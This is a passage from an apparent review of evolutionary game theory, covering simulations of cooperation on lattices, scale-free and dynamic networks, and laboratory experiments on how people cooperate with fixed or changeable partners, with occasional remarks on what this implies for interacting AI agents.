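The last threshold agrees with May's account, in which blocks of defectors keep growing at the corners when T is above 1.8. May also reports that clusters of cooperators grow when T is below 2. On a straight border between the two types, a cooperator scores 6, counting its game with itself. A defector facing it touches three cooperators and scores 3T, which is less than 6 when T is below 2. Between 1.8 and 2, then, defectors gain ground at corners and lose it along straight edges. Neither type takes over, and the pattern on the lattice keeps changing, but the share of agents that cooperate settles at about 31.8 per cent for almost any starting arrangement.

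If agents don't play against themselves, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate scores only 8, and the thresholds change. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) puts the churning range between 1.6 and 5/3, with about 30 per cent cooperators inside it. On irregular grids, where an agent's neighbours are all those within a certain distance, Nowak found more static patterns, and the final share of cooperators depended on the starting conditions. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, used similar local comparisons to sort the possible outcomes into five regimes, from complete invasion by defectors to a majority of cooperators in large areas.

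In these simulations, a defector's spread is limited because it earns nothing from neighbours that have copied it. The founder's score drops from 8T to 0 in a single round once all eight neighbours copy it, whereas a cooperator gains a cooperating partner each time a neighbour copies it. This happens only because the agents that copy a player are also the ones that play against it, the same overlap that the formulas for separate playing and copying networks required.

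Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, analyse the straight border for any payoffs, assuming agents don't play against themselves. In the donation game, a cooperator on the border earns 5b − 8c and the defector opposite earns 3b, so the cooperators advance if b/c is above 4. The weak-selection rule b/c > k, by contrast, requires b/c above 8. Copying the best neighbour favours cooperators more because an agent on the border considers only its top-scoring neighbour, and cooperators with many cooperating neighbours score highly.

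### Updating together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's results needed a global clock to synchronize agents' updates, which societies seldom have. They put a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 lattice of cooperators. The churning pattern appeared as before when all agents updated together, but when at most one agent updated at a time, the whole lattice was defecting within about a hundred generations. In one generation, each agent updates once on average.

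The straight border illustrates what goes wrong. If T is 1.9 and agents also play themselves, a cooperator on the border scores 6 and a defector scores 5.7. If all the defectors on the border switch at once, the cooperators advance and the border stays straight. But if only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbors each and score 7.6. The highest-scoring cooperators next to the agent that switched score only 7, so it switches back at its next update. Defectors at corners score 9.5, more than the 9 scored by cooperators surrounded by other cooperators, so they keep advancing.

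Nowak and Sigmund replied that this collapse occurs only in a limited range of T, and that in much of the rest some cooperators persist whether agents update all at once or one at a time. They also ran simulations in which an agent copies each neighbour with a probability proportional to its score, instead of always copying the top scorer. Cooperation then survived only in a rather small range of T, though the range was larger when agents updated one at a time. The objection therefore holds for the churning regime, but not for lattices in general.

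In some of the simulations in that survey, cooperators died out even though they consistently earned more on average than defectors. The cooperators with high earnings were deep inside clusters, where they had no defectors next to them to convert. Defectors earned more at the borders of the clusters, where agents compared the two strategies.

Owners of AI agents probably review their agents' settings at different times, so the version in which agents update one at a time seems the closer match. Owners may also rely on old scores. When Huberman and Glance had agents update separately using delayed scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

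### The snowdrift game

The type of dilemma also matters. Suppose two agents rely on the same product database, and either can correct its errors. A corrected database is worth 3 to each of them, and the work costs 2, or 1 each if they share it. If both do the work, each earns 2. If only one does, it earns 1 and the other earns 3, and if neither does, both get nothing. This is the snowdrift game, named after two drivers who must dig out a blocked road. Its payoffs are the same as those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, except that a lone cooperator earns 1 instead of losing 1.

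Here cooperation survives without a network. If a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1 + x on average and a defector earns 3x. Cooperators earn more when x is below 1/2, and defectors earn more when it is above, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

*Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (Hauert and Doebeli, 2004) reports that cooperators died out on the lattice when the work took a lot of effort relative to its benefit, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population. Hauert explains in EvoLudo, his online collection of tutorials on evolutionary games, that each agent's best choice is to do the opposite of its neighbours. Cooperators therefore form thin, branching skeletons rather than compact blocks, and a cooperator on a thin branch has defectors on both sides. According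 to EvoLudo, the result holds on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, and under both kinds of timing.

This result does not hold for every copying rule. Nowak and Sigmund describe earlier simulations by Killingback and Doebeli of a game with the same structure, in which the lattice generally left fewer defectors than a well-mixed population. Those agents copied their best neighbour, whereas Hauert and Doebeli's used pairwise comparison with a random neighbour. With the database payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13 and the defector opposite earns 9, so the cooperators advance when agents copy their best neighbour.

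### Hubs

On a lattice, every agent has the same number of ties. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, Santos and Pacheco (2005) instead simulated networks with hubs. They grew networks of 10,000 agents, with about four ties each on average, by adding agents that were more likely to connect to those that already had many ties. Agents again used pairwise comparison, based on total payoffs. Cooperators dominated at all temptation values from 1 to 2, and also in the snowdrift game.

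A defecting hub earns a lot at first, but its income falls as its partners copy it. Suppose T is 1.5 and a hub defects against 40 cooperating partners, which earns it 60. Its small partners, with four ties each, earn 3 at most, so they start to copy it. Each partner that switches to defection reduces the hub's income by 1.5. After 14 have switched, the hub has 26 cooperating partners left and earns 39.

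Suppose one of those 26 is another hub, which cooperates and has 40 cooperating partners. It keeps earning 40 no matter how many of its partners copy it. Eventually the defecting hub compares itself with the cooperating one and switches. It then earns 26 from its remaining cooperating partners, far more than any of the small agents around it earns, so the agents that had copied its defection return to cooperating.

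This account depends on adding up each agent's payoffs. A small agent that defects against four cooperators earns 6 in total, so a hub earning 40 won't copy it. Per deal, however, the small defector earns 1.5 and the cooperating hub slightly less than 1. If agents compare averages, the hub is likely to copy the small defector and then spread defection. The same caution about averaged payoffs applied to the exact results for weak selection.

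The other hidden assumption is that ties are free. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) charged agents for each interaction. In the example, the cooperating hub has 41 ties, including the one to the defecting hub. If each tie costs 0.9 per round, the cooperating hub nets 3.1 and the small defector 2.4, reducing the hub's lead from 34 to 0.7. If each tie costs 1, the hub nets −1 and the small defector 2, so having many partners is now a disadvantage and no agent has reason to imitate the hub.

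Each interaction between AI agents uses computing time, which costs money, and owners can easily look at profit per deal instead of total profit. Hubs may therefore protect cooperation less among AI agents than the scale-free simulations suggest, even if owners do copy successful agents.

### Shortcuts, blocks and stars

Real networks are rarely as regular as a lattice, and a few ties to distant agents can spread defection beyond a neighbourhood that had contained it. On the lattice, a lone defector with T = 1.3 would set off an endless cycle in which defection spreads to a block of agents and then shrinks back. If one of the defector's ties leads to a distant cooperator, that cooperator also copies it and starts a second outbreak. These shortcuts can spread cooperation too. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, Masuda and Aihara (2003) compared networks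 ranging from regular lattices to random ones, and judged small-world networks best when they took into account how fast cooperation spread.

The far end of that range, where all ties are random, is clearly worse for cooperators at moderate temptations. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, compared a 100-by-100 lattice with a random network of the same size, in which every agent also had eight ties. The agents followed Nowak and May's copying rule but did not play themselves. Half of them, chosen at random, started as cooperators. The percentages of cooperators after 100 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting, were:

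| Temptation | Lattice | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| 1.20 | 89.7 | 49.9 |
| 1.40 | 82.4 | 21.1 |
| 1.55 | 88.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.60 | 43.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.65 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.70 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 1.80 | 0.005 | 0.4 |

Both networks have the same number of agents and ties, so the difference comes from how the ties are arranged. Cooperators on the lattice can form compact groups and support one another because it is highly clustered, while the random network has hardly any clustering. Segovia-Martin used only one random network, but with 10,000 agents another would probably have given similar figures. On the lattice, patches were still growing when the runs for 1.60 and 1.65 ended, which may explain why the figure for 1.65 is below the 30 per cent that Nowak gives for this range.

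Segovia-Martin also classified the surviving groups of cooperators and found that, above T = 5/3, those on the lattice were all full rectangles of at least three by three. In a three-by-three block, the middle cooperator scores 8, those on the sides 5 and those at the corners 3, while the best-placed defector outside scores 3T. If 3T is below 5, the block grows. If 3T is between 5 and 8, the outer cooperators still copy the one in the middle, and the block neither grows nor shrinks.

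Such a block could therefore last up to T = 8/3, but cooperation almost disappears at T = 5/3. A random start has about 20 three-by-three squares, out of 10,000 possible, that contain only cooperators. At T = 1.70, though, only about one run in four or five ended with a block left. The other blocks were lost because stray cooperators nearby raised the scores of the surrounding defectors before the blocks could settle. Segovia-Martin concludes that the collapse comes from the way clusters form, since blocks that do form remain viable.

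On the random network, the surviving groups of cooperators were mostly stars, in which a central cooperator has eight cooperating partners. The centre scores 8. Each outer member may have seven defecting partners and score only 1, but it keeps copying the centre because the centre has the highest score among its partners. Such a star would survive up to T = 8.

This seems unlikely under other copying rules. An outer member that compared itself with one random partner would usually find a defector earning at least T, more than its own payoff of 1, and would tend to switch. The same applies to the corners of a block. These traps for cooperation seem to depend on an extreme copying rule, so they are poor evidence that a cluster of cooperating AI agents would last.

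### Dropping bad partners

In the simulations so far, agents could not change their neighbours. In *Cooperation prevails when individuals adjust their social ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) let them do so. At each step, an agent either compares itself with a neighbour and reconsiders its behaviour, or reconsiders a tie. Every agent prefers cooperating partners, so an agent with a defecting neighbour tries to replace it with one of that neighbour's own neighbours. If the two disagree about keeping the tie, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to decide.

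In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector with ten cooperating partners earns 30, and a cooperator with ten earns 20. If four partners leave the defector, its earnings fall to 18, and imitation starts to favour the cooperator. But if agents revise their ties much less often than their behaviour, the defector's partners copy it before they leave. Santos and colleagues found that cooperators took over the population when agents revised ties faster than a critical speed. The rule for settling disagreements over ties gives defectors some protection, because a rich defector can often keep partners who want to leave.

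The change in ties also produces hubs, because agents that leave defectors gather around cooperators. This brings back the problem of averages. With six partners left, the defector in the example still earns 3 per deal against the cooperator's 2, and it will continue to do so until its last cooperating partner leaves. An owner who looks at profit per deal would see no reason to stop defecting.

### Cheap talk

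Agents that can't change partners might at least ask them what they intend. Messages that cost nothing and bind nobody are known as cheap talk, and in a simple model they should be useless, because defectors can promise anything. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, tested this in the donation game with four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Signals an intention to cooperate | Then |
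|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates only if the partner signalled |
| Open defector | No | Defects |
| Deceptive defector | Yes | Defects |

Reasoning also lowers the payoffs of conditional cooperators and deceptive defectors, by an amount Song and colleagues measured relative to a gain of 1 from mutual cooperation. Once payoffs strongly influenced copying, talk did not sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population, but it often did on a 200-by-200 lattice where each agent had four neighbours. The agents updated one at a time by comparing themselves with a random neighbour, over 30,000 rounds of updates.

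The results for b/c = 6 are typical of a fairly hard dilemma in this model. When reasoning was free, deceptive defectors dominated. With a reasoning cost of up to about 0.14, conditional cooperators survived alongside both kinds of defector. Between about 0.16 and 0.26, deceptive defectors disappeared and unconditional cooperators became established. Above roughly 0.27, open defectors dominated.

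Cooperation lasted because the types replaced one another in a cycle. Open defectors exploit unconditional cooperators and replace them. Conditional cooperators replace open defectors, because they earn well from each other and refuse to help agents that stay silent. Where few defectors are left, unconditional cooperators replace conditional ones, because they lose no payoff to reasoning. The defectors can then return. The lattice keeps conditional cooperators close enough together to benefit from each other.

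A moderate cost helps because it falls on deceptive defectors too, but not on open defectors. It therefore removes the deceptive defectors, which are the only ones that can exploit a conditional cooperator. This result assumes that lying takes as much effort as checking what a partner has signalled. Song and colleagues acknowledge that different costs could change the dynamics. For a language-model agent, sending a false promise may take no more computation than sending a true one, in which case the model gives little reason for optimism.

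### Changing the update rule

In all these simulations, agents imitate each other. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, review many alternatives, including best response, in which an agent chooses the behaviour with the highest payoff against its neighbours' current behaviour. In the donation game, defection always has the highest payoff, so on any network all best responders defect once each has updated. In the snowdrift game with the database payoffs, a best responder cooperates if fewer than half of its partners do, so some cooperation survives.

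Even among rules based on imitation, the effect of a lattice varies a good deal. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated a wide range of two-player games, networks and update rules because earlier studies contradicted one another. They rejected the common view that the effect of spatial structure is robust to a change of update rule. The two results on the snowdrift game are an example of the effect changing with the rule.

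The finding that some cooperators can persist on a lattice is fairly robust. It still holds when agents update separately and when whom they copy is somewhat random, though in a narrower range of payoffs. The constant share of 31.8 per cent and the blocks and stars are much less robust, because they occur only when agents always copy the top scorer. The advantage of hubs is somewhere in between. It doesn't depend on such strict copying, but agents must compare total scores, and keeping a tie must reduce those scores only slightly.

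In most of these models with fixed partners, defection is contained because a defector's imitators are also its victims, so it earns less as they copy it. Without imitation, a lone defector on the lattice converts nobody, but it keeps all eight of its victims and earns 8T in every round. With partner switching, a defector loses income when its partners leave, whether or not anyone copies it. Of the mechanisms simulated here, partner switching is therefore the most likely to work among agents that don't imitate, provided that they can recognise a defector and have other partners available.

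## Experiments with people on fixed networks

In models and simulations, the programmer decides how agents learn. Researchers can test whether people copy successful neighbours by placing them on a network in a laboratory and paying them what they earn in the game. People mostly don't copy successful neighbours, and in most of these experiments cooperation declined on fixed networks much as it did without a fixed network. One exception was a set of experiments on rings where each person had few neighbours and help was worth a lot.

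### Lattices of students

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, a student chose to cooperate or defect and played that choice against all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game in which cooperating costs €0.10 and gives the other player €0.30, with €0.10 added to each player's payoff from every pairing.

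In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer moved everyone to a new position each round. Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with changing ones. It then declined in both types of group, with no significant difference between them, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At the start, 62 per cent of choices matched the rule of copying the best-scoring neighbour. With only two actions available, a random choice matches this rule half of the time, so Traulsen and colleagues treated the 38 per cent that did not match as half of all random choices. This implies that about 76 per cent of the first choices were random. By the same formula, this share had fallen to about 31 per cent by the 24th round. Simulated agents that chose at random this often cooperated about equally with fixed and changing neighbours, because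 random switches break up clusters.

Sixteen people may be too few for clusters to form. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) came much closer to Nowak and May's simulations, with 169 students in Madrid on a 13-by-13 lattice where each had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing.

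The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours, then 58 with fixed neighbours again, in new positions. In the first phase, cooperation began above 50 per cent, fell for about 25 rounds and then levelled off. With changing neighbours, it stayed around 20 per cent. When fixed neighbours returned, it jumped to 32 per cent, apparently because players saw fixed ties as a reason to try cooperating again, but it then sank back to roughly the previous level.

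Grujić and colleagues also simulated agents that copy their best neighbour, using the same lattice and payoffs. Cooperation in the simulations ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, never near the level they saw in the students. More than 70 per cent of the students' choices matched the copying rule, but the choices matched about as often when the researchers randomly reassigned the players' records to other positions on the lattice, which they did a thousand times. No student reported having copied the best neighbour.

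### Changing the shape of the network

Lattices lack hubs, which in simulations protected cooperation best. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested hubs with 1,229 school students in the Spanish region of Aragón. They put 625 on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a heterogeneous network where most people had few neighbours and some had up to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in Madrid. The mean share of cooperative choices was:

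| | Fixed ties | Reshuffled ties |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 625 people | 0.368 | 0.292 |
| Heterogeneous network, 604 people | 0.405 | 0.322 |

Cooperation was about 0.08 higher with fixed ties than with reshuffled ties on both networks, but the difference could also come from experience, because everyone played the 51 rounds with fixed ties first and the 59 with reshuffled ties second. With fixed ties, cooperation started around 60 per cent and fell to about 30 per cent, whereas the reshuffled phase started at the low level. Much of the gap therefore comes from the early rounds with fixed ties. The Madrid experiment, which went back to fixed ties at the end, suggests that fixing the ties revives cooperation only briefly.

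The difference between the two networks is smaller still, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute it to a slightly higher starting level on the heterogeneous network. They ran each network only once, but they saw nothing close to the large advantage that simulations had predicted for networks with hubs.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) kept the number of ties constant and varied their arrangement. In each game, 24 people with five neighbours each decided how much of 10 points to contribute to a project shared with those neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random network with a coefficient of 0.09. Across 23 games of ten rounds, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks.

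### Conditional cooperation

To find out what people do if they don't copy their best neighbour, Grujić and colleagues calculated how often players cooperated, given their own action in the previous round and the number of neighbours who had cooperated in that round. In the last phase, players who had just cooperated showed conditional cooperation, meaning that they were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. The chance was above 50 per cent if at least three of their eight neighbours had done so.

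Players who had just defected, by contrast, seldom cooperated, and if anything did so slightly less when more of their neighbours cooperated, which looks like exploitation. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation because the reaction depends on a player's own last action. Some of this moodiness could reflect differences between people, since someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a cooperative person. To reduce this problem, the researchers also analysed the conditional cooperators separately from players who nearly always did the same thing.

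By their count, the last phase had 91 conditional cooperators, 69 people who always or mostly defected, and 9 who always or mostly cooperated. In the phase with changing neighbours, players who had just cooperated were no longer more likely to cooperate again when their neighbours had cooperated. This makes sense if people are trying to reward and punish particular neighbours, because a reward has no effect on someone who is about to leave.

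Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same moody pattern on both of their networks. They also found that the largest difference in payoff per tie that a player could see did not predict that player's next choice. Traulsen and colleagues, however, found that players were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other behaviour earned more. These two findings can be reconciled, because a cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little and so tends to see a large gap between their own payoff and a defector's. A player who reacts only to the lack of cooperation will then seem to react to the gap.

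The theory of hubs depends on people reacting to payoffs. In the earlier example, a defecting hub switched to cooperation because a cooperating hub earned more. A conditional cooperator in the same position would instead look at how many of its partners cooperate. Many of them have stopped by then, so it has less reason to cooperate than before, and the rich hub counts as one cooperating neighbour among dozens. Small players don't give the rich hub extra weight either, so its success doesn't make them more likely to follow it, even though a hub still affects more people than anyone else.

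*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modeled a population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. The model predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The experiment in Aragón agreed with this prediction, but the model did not account for the slow decline in cooperation that continued after the first rounds.

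However, the Aragón experiment did not fully test the effect of hubs. To stop players from guessing how many ties their neighbours had, the screen showed payoffs per tie, so nobody could see that hubs earned more in total. Even a perfect imitator would have compared earnings per tie, where hubs have no advantage. People may respond differently when they can see a neighbour's higher total earnings.

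### Rings where cooperation lasted

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicts no benefit from a network. They tested the condition b/c > k (the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeds the number of neighbours), which Ohtsuki and colleagues had derived for agents that copy success. Players were placed on a ring and linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60. After every round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

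In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale University played in a laboratory, in 13 sessions of about eight people. Each player had two neighbours on a ring, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. When neighbours were fixed, cooperation stayed high and did not decline significantly. When the computer reshuffled the ring every round, cooperation fell, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than on the fixed rings (p = 0.039).

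For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online for 48 sessions of about 24 people and 15 rounds each. They combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k). b/c was greater than k in three of the nine combinations (a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four). In these three, cooperation on the fixed rings dropped at first and then held steady. It kept falling in the other six, and also in the same three when the researchers reshuffled the players. Cooperation ended no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was lower.

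The researchers also measured assortment, which is the average share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate, minus the average share of a defector's neighbours who cooperate. If these shares are 70 and 50 per cent, assortment is 0.2. The derivation of b/c > k depends on this difference. Assortment rose clearly above zero when b/c was greater than k, but not when b/c was less than or equal to k. Defectors earned more than cooperators when b/c was less than or equal to k, but not significantly more when it was greater.

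This does not prove that the players imitated success. People can also keep their old behaviour, as under imitation updating, where the condition is b/c > k + 2. Only one of the three favourable combinations, two neighbours and a b/c ratio of 6, meets that condition.

Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people keep cooperating as long as they come out ahead, without looking at anyone else's earnings. This would also produce a threshold at b/c = k. When b/c = 6, cooperating with four neighbours costs 40 points, and a single cooperating neighbour gives back 60. With six neighbours it costs 60, so one cooperating neighbour only just covers it.

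### Why the results differ

For games that aren't donation games, Rand and colleagues calculate an equivalent of b/c from the four payoffs. With the Madrid and Aragón payoffs it is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or about 5.7. This allows a comparison of all the experiments:

| Experiment | People per network | Ties per person | b/c or equivalent | Fixed ties sustained high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
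| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 2.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous | 604 | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, b/c > k | about 8 or 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, b/c ≤ k | about 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No |

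Rand and colleagues give a ratio of 2.7 for Suri and Watts. The instructions to players imply about 3.3, since a player who contributed a point lost 0.6 and gave each of five neighbours 0.4. Both figures are well below five.

Payoffs and degree thus explain the first three failures, but not the one in Aragón, where the ratio exceeded the number of ties on the lattice and the average number on the other network. Rand and colleagues point out that the Aragón experiment ran each network only once, and that school students may experiment more than older players. On Rand and colleagues' own rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time in favourable combinations and 14.1 per cent in the others. The figure in the German experiment was 28 per cent, though from only 45 cases. It is hard to tell whether experimenting makes cooperation fail or people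 experiment more because cooperation is already failing.

The idea that people cooperate as long as they come out ahead doesn't explain the Aragón result either. Cooperation declined even though, with those payoffs, cooperators could never lose money and gained if even one neighbour cooperated. Perhaps people compare their earnings with what they hoped to earn, or resent being exploited.

The length of play may also have contributed. In Madrid, cooperation took about 25 rounds to settle, and the online rings ran for only 15. The laboratory rings ran for 50, but they had about eight people with two neighbours each, conditions in which ordinary reciprocity works best. If a player with two neighbours stops cooperating because one of them defected, this hurts only one innocent person. With eight neighbours, it hurts seven, who may then retaliate. Rand and colleagues reply that players in the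 failed combinations also had fixed neighbours, so repeated play alone cannot explain the success. They are right, but a high ratio and few neighbours probably also make reciprocity easier.

Finally, the experiments gave players different information. Suri and Watts showed players their neighbours' contributions but not their neighbours' earnings, so players could not copy the highest earner. In an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, some networks met the condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but cooperation still failed. However, those players had to work out the payoff rules for themselves.

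Fixed ties can therefore sustain cooperation among people when each person has few partners and the benefit of helping is several times its cost. The evidence for b/c > k as an exact threshold is weaker, because it comes from one research team's experiments on rings of about two dozen people, and the largest experiment does not fit it.

### How far defection spreads from person to person

When people cooperate conditionally, defection can spread even if nobody copies more successful neighbours. If one person defects, a neighbour may cooperate less, and then the neighbour's neighbours may do the same. Fowler and Christakis (2009) reported in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* that such effects reach up to three steps.

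They reanalysed public goods games with 240 people, who played six rounds in groups of four. The groups changed every round so that no two people met twice. Each person could contribute up to 20 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. If B was in a group with A in one round and with C in the next, A might affect C through B, even though A and C had not met.

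For every extra unit that A contributed, B contributed 0.19 more in the next round and C contributed 0.07 more in the round after that. Giving less likewise led others to give less. At the third step, the estimate was 0.03 and not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The third step was significant, at 0.06, only in a version of the game where players could pay to punish each other. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) later found that influence lasted longer and spread further when punishment was cheap and severe.

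The third step is doubtful for another reason. If influence passes along a chain, the effects should roughly multiply. Two steps of 0.19 would give 0.04, which is within the margin of error of the 0.07 that Fowler and Christakis estimated. With punishment, where the first step was 0.18, three steps would give 0.006, about a tenth of the reported 0.06. Something else may therefore be involved, such as general differences in generosity between sessions.

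Suri and Watts tested the spread of behaviour directly on their fixed networks, using computer players that always contributed everything or nothing. They placed four in each network so that nearly every person was next to exactly one. People contributed more when the computer players gave everything and less when they gave nothing. Clustering made neighbours behave more alike, so it strengthened the effect of bad examples as well as good ones. This may be why the shape of the network made no difference to the average contribution.

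Suri and Watts then placed the four computer players, all contributing everything, in two adjacent pairs, so that some people were two steps away from them. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions did in games without computer players. People next to two computer players gave less than people next to one, but more than people next to none. They suggest that too much generosity nearby encourages free-riding.

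The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If a computer player gave 6 points more than a person would have, then by Fowler and Christakis's estimate, someone two steps away would give about 0.4 points more, which would be hard to detect in 20 games. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* also reports that both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread in relatively fixed networks, so influence between direct neighbours seems well established.

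For fixed networks, the experiment by Suri and Watts deserves more weight than the data of Fowler and Christakis. Suri and Watts controlled the source of the influence, and two steps in their network meant two ties between people who kept the same neighbours. In Fowler and Christakis's data, a step is a move from one temporary group to the next, so their estimates are more relevant to populations in which strangers keep meeting, as buying agents in an open market might.

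Suri and Watts tested whether behaviour spreads beyond direct neighbours only with computer players that contributed everything. They showed that a persistent defector lowers its neighbours' contributions, but did not test whether the neighbours of those neighbours also contribute less. Defection could spread further than cooperation did in their experiment, because conditional cooperators can react differently to generous and defecting neighbours. A generous neighbour may also tempt them to free-ride, while a defecting neighbour gives them nothing to exploit.

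## Experiments with people who can change partners

In most experiments on fixed networks, people make one choice for all their neighbours, so they can't stop helping a defector unless they stop helping everyone. If they can change partners, they can drop the defector and keep cooperating with the rest.

### Slow and fast changes of partner

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed ties with ties that players could change. About 800 volunteers took part online in groups of about 20, according to *Study on Cooperation Finds Subjects Online* (Reston, 2011). At the start, 20 per cent of the possible ties existed, so a typical player had four partners. In each round, players either paid 50 points per partner to give each partner 100, or paid nothing. Every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

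In one condition the ties stayed fixed, and in another the computer reshuffled them every round. In the remaining two, the computer randomly picked 10 per cent (slow) or 30 per cent (fast) of all pairs of players after each round. One member of each pair then learned what the other had just done, and could cut the tie between them, or create one if there was none, without the other's consent.

These rules let us estimate how many points a player loses by defecting. Suppose the player's group contains four partners and 15 strangers, all of whom cooperate and want only cooperators as partners. Defecting once saves the player 4 × 50 = 200 points. In the fast condition, each of the other 19 people has a 15 per cent chance of deciding after the round whether to have a tie with this player. On average, 0.6 partners leave and 2.25 strangers decline a tie they would otherwise have created. The player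 loses 50 points a round for each missing tie until it is restored at a later opportunity or the game ends.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Partners who leave | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New partners missed | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Average cost of a missing tie | 143 | 91 |
| Total loss | 136 | 259 |
| Gain from defecting once | 200 | 200 |

Defecting once therefore yields a net gain in the slow condition but not in the fast one. In both, most of the loss comes from strangers who avoid forming ties with the defector. The loss also depends on how many points a tie yields. If only two-thirds of the others cooperated, an average tie would yield about 17 points a round instead of 50, and defecting would yield a net gain at either speed. The threat of exclusion deters defection best where cooperation is already common or cooperators are already connected to each other.

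In the experiment, cooperation declined when ties were fixed, reshuffled or slow to change, but stayed high when ties could change quickly. Rand told the Harvard Gazette (2011) that people were more likely to form ties with cooperators and much more likely to break ties with defectors.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, a later analysis of the same data, points out that players did not see what their neighbours earned. They could not simply copy the highest earner, so being able to change partners protected cooperation without the imitation that network reciprocity depends on.

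Defection still spread from neighbour to neighbour in the fast condition, because cooperators with more defecting neighbours were more likely to start defecting. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* concludes that defectors in this condition were fairly likely to return to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract new partners. The evidence for this is mixed, because across all rounds, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation if more of their neighbours cooperated.

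### Why people tolerate defectors

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which ties to change, whereas players in the 2011 experiment could decide only about the people the computer picked for them. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. Players could cut any tie on their own, but a new tie needed the other person's consent. The limit on how many changes each player could make over the whole game ranged from one to 55, depending on the condition.

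When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80 and 100 per cent, while it declined on fixed networks. Even a single change every three rounds increased cooperation significantly. In the slow condition of the 2011 experiment, cooperation still fell, although players had about one decision per round, three times as many. Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect to free choice of partners and the need for consent.

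Experience may also have helped. The 94 games used only 108 people, who each played about 21 times on average. The statistical analysis accounted for this repetition, but people who have played 20 games together may behave differently from strangers. Participants also knew when the game would end, and cooperation collapsed in the last rounds, when losing a partner no longer mattered much.

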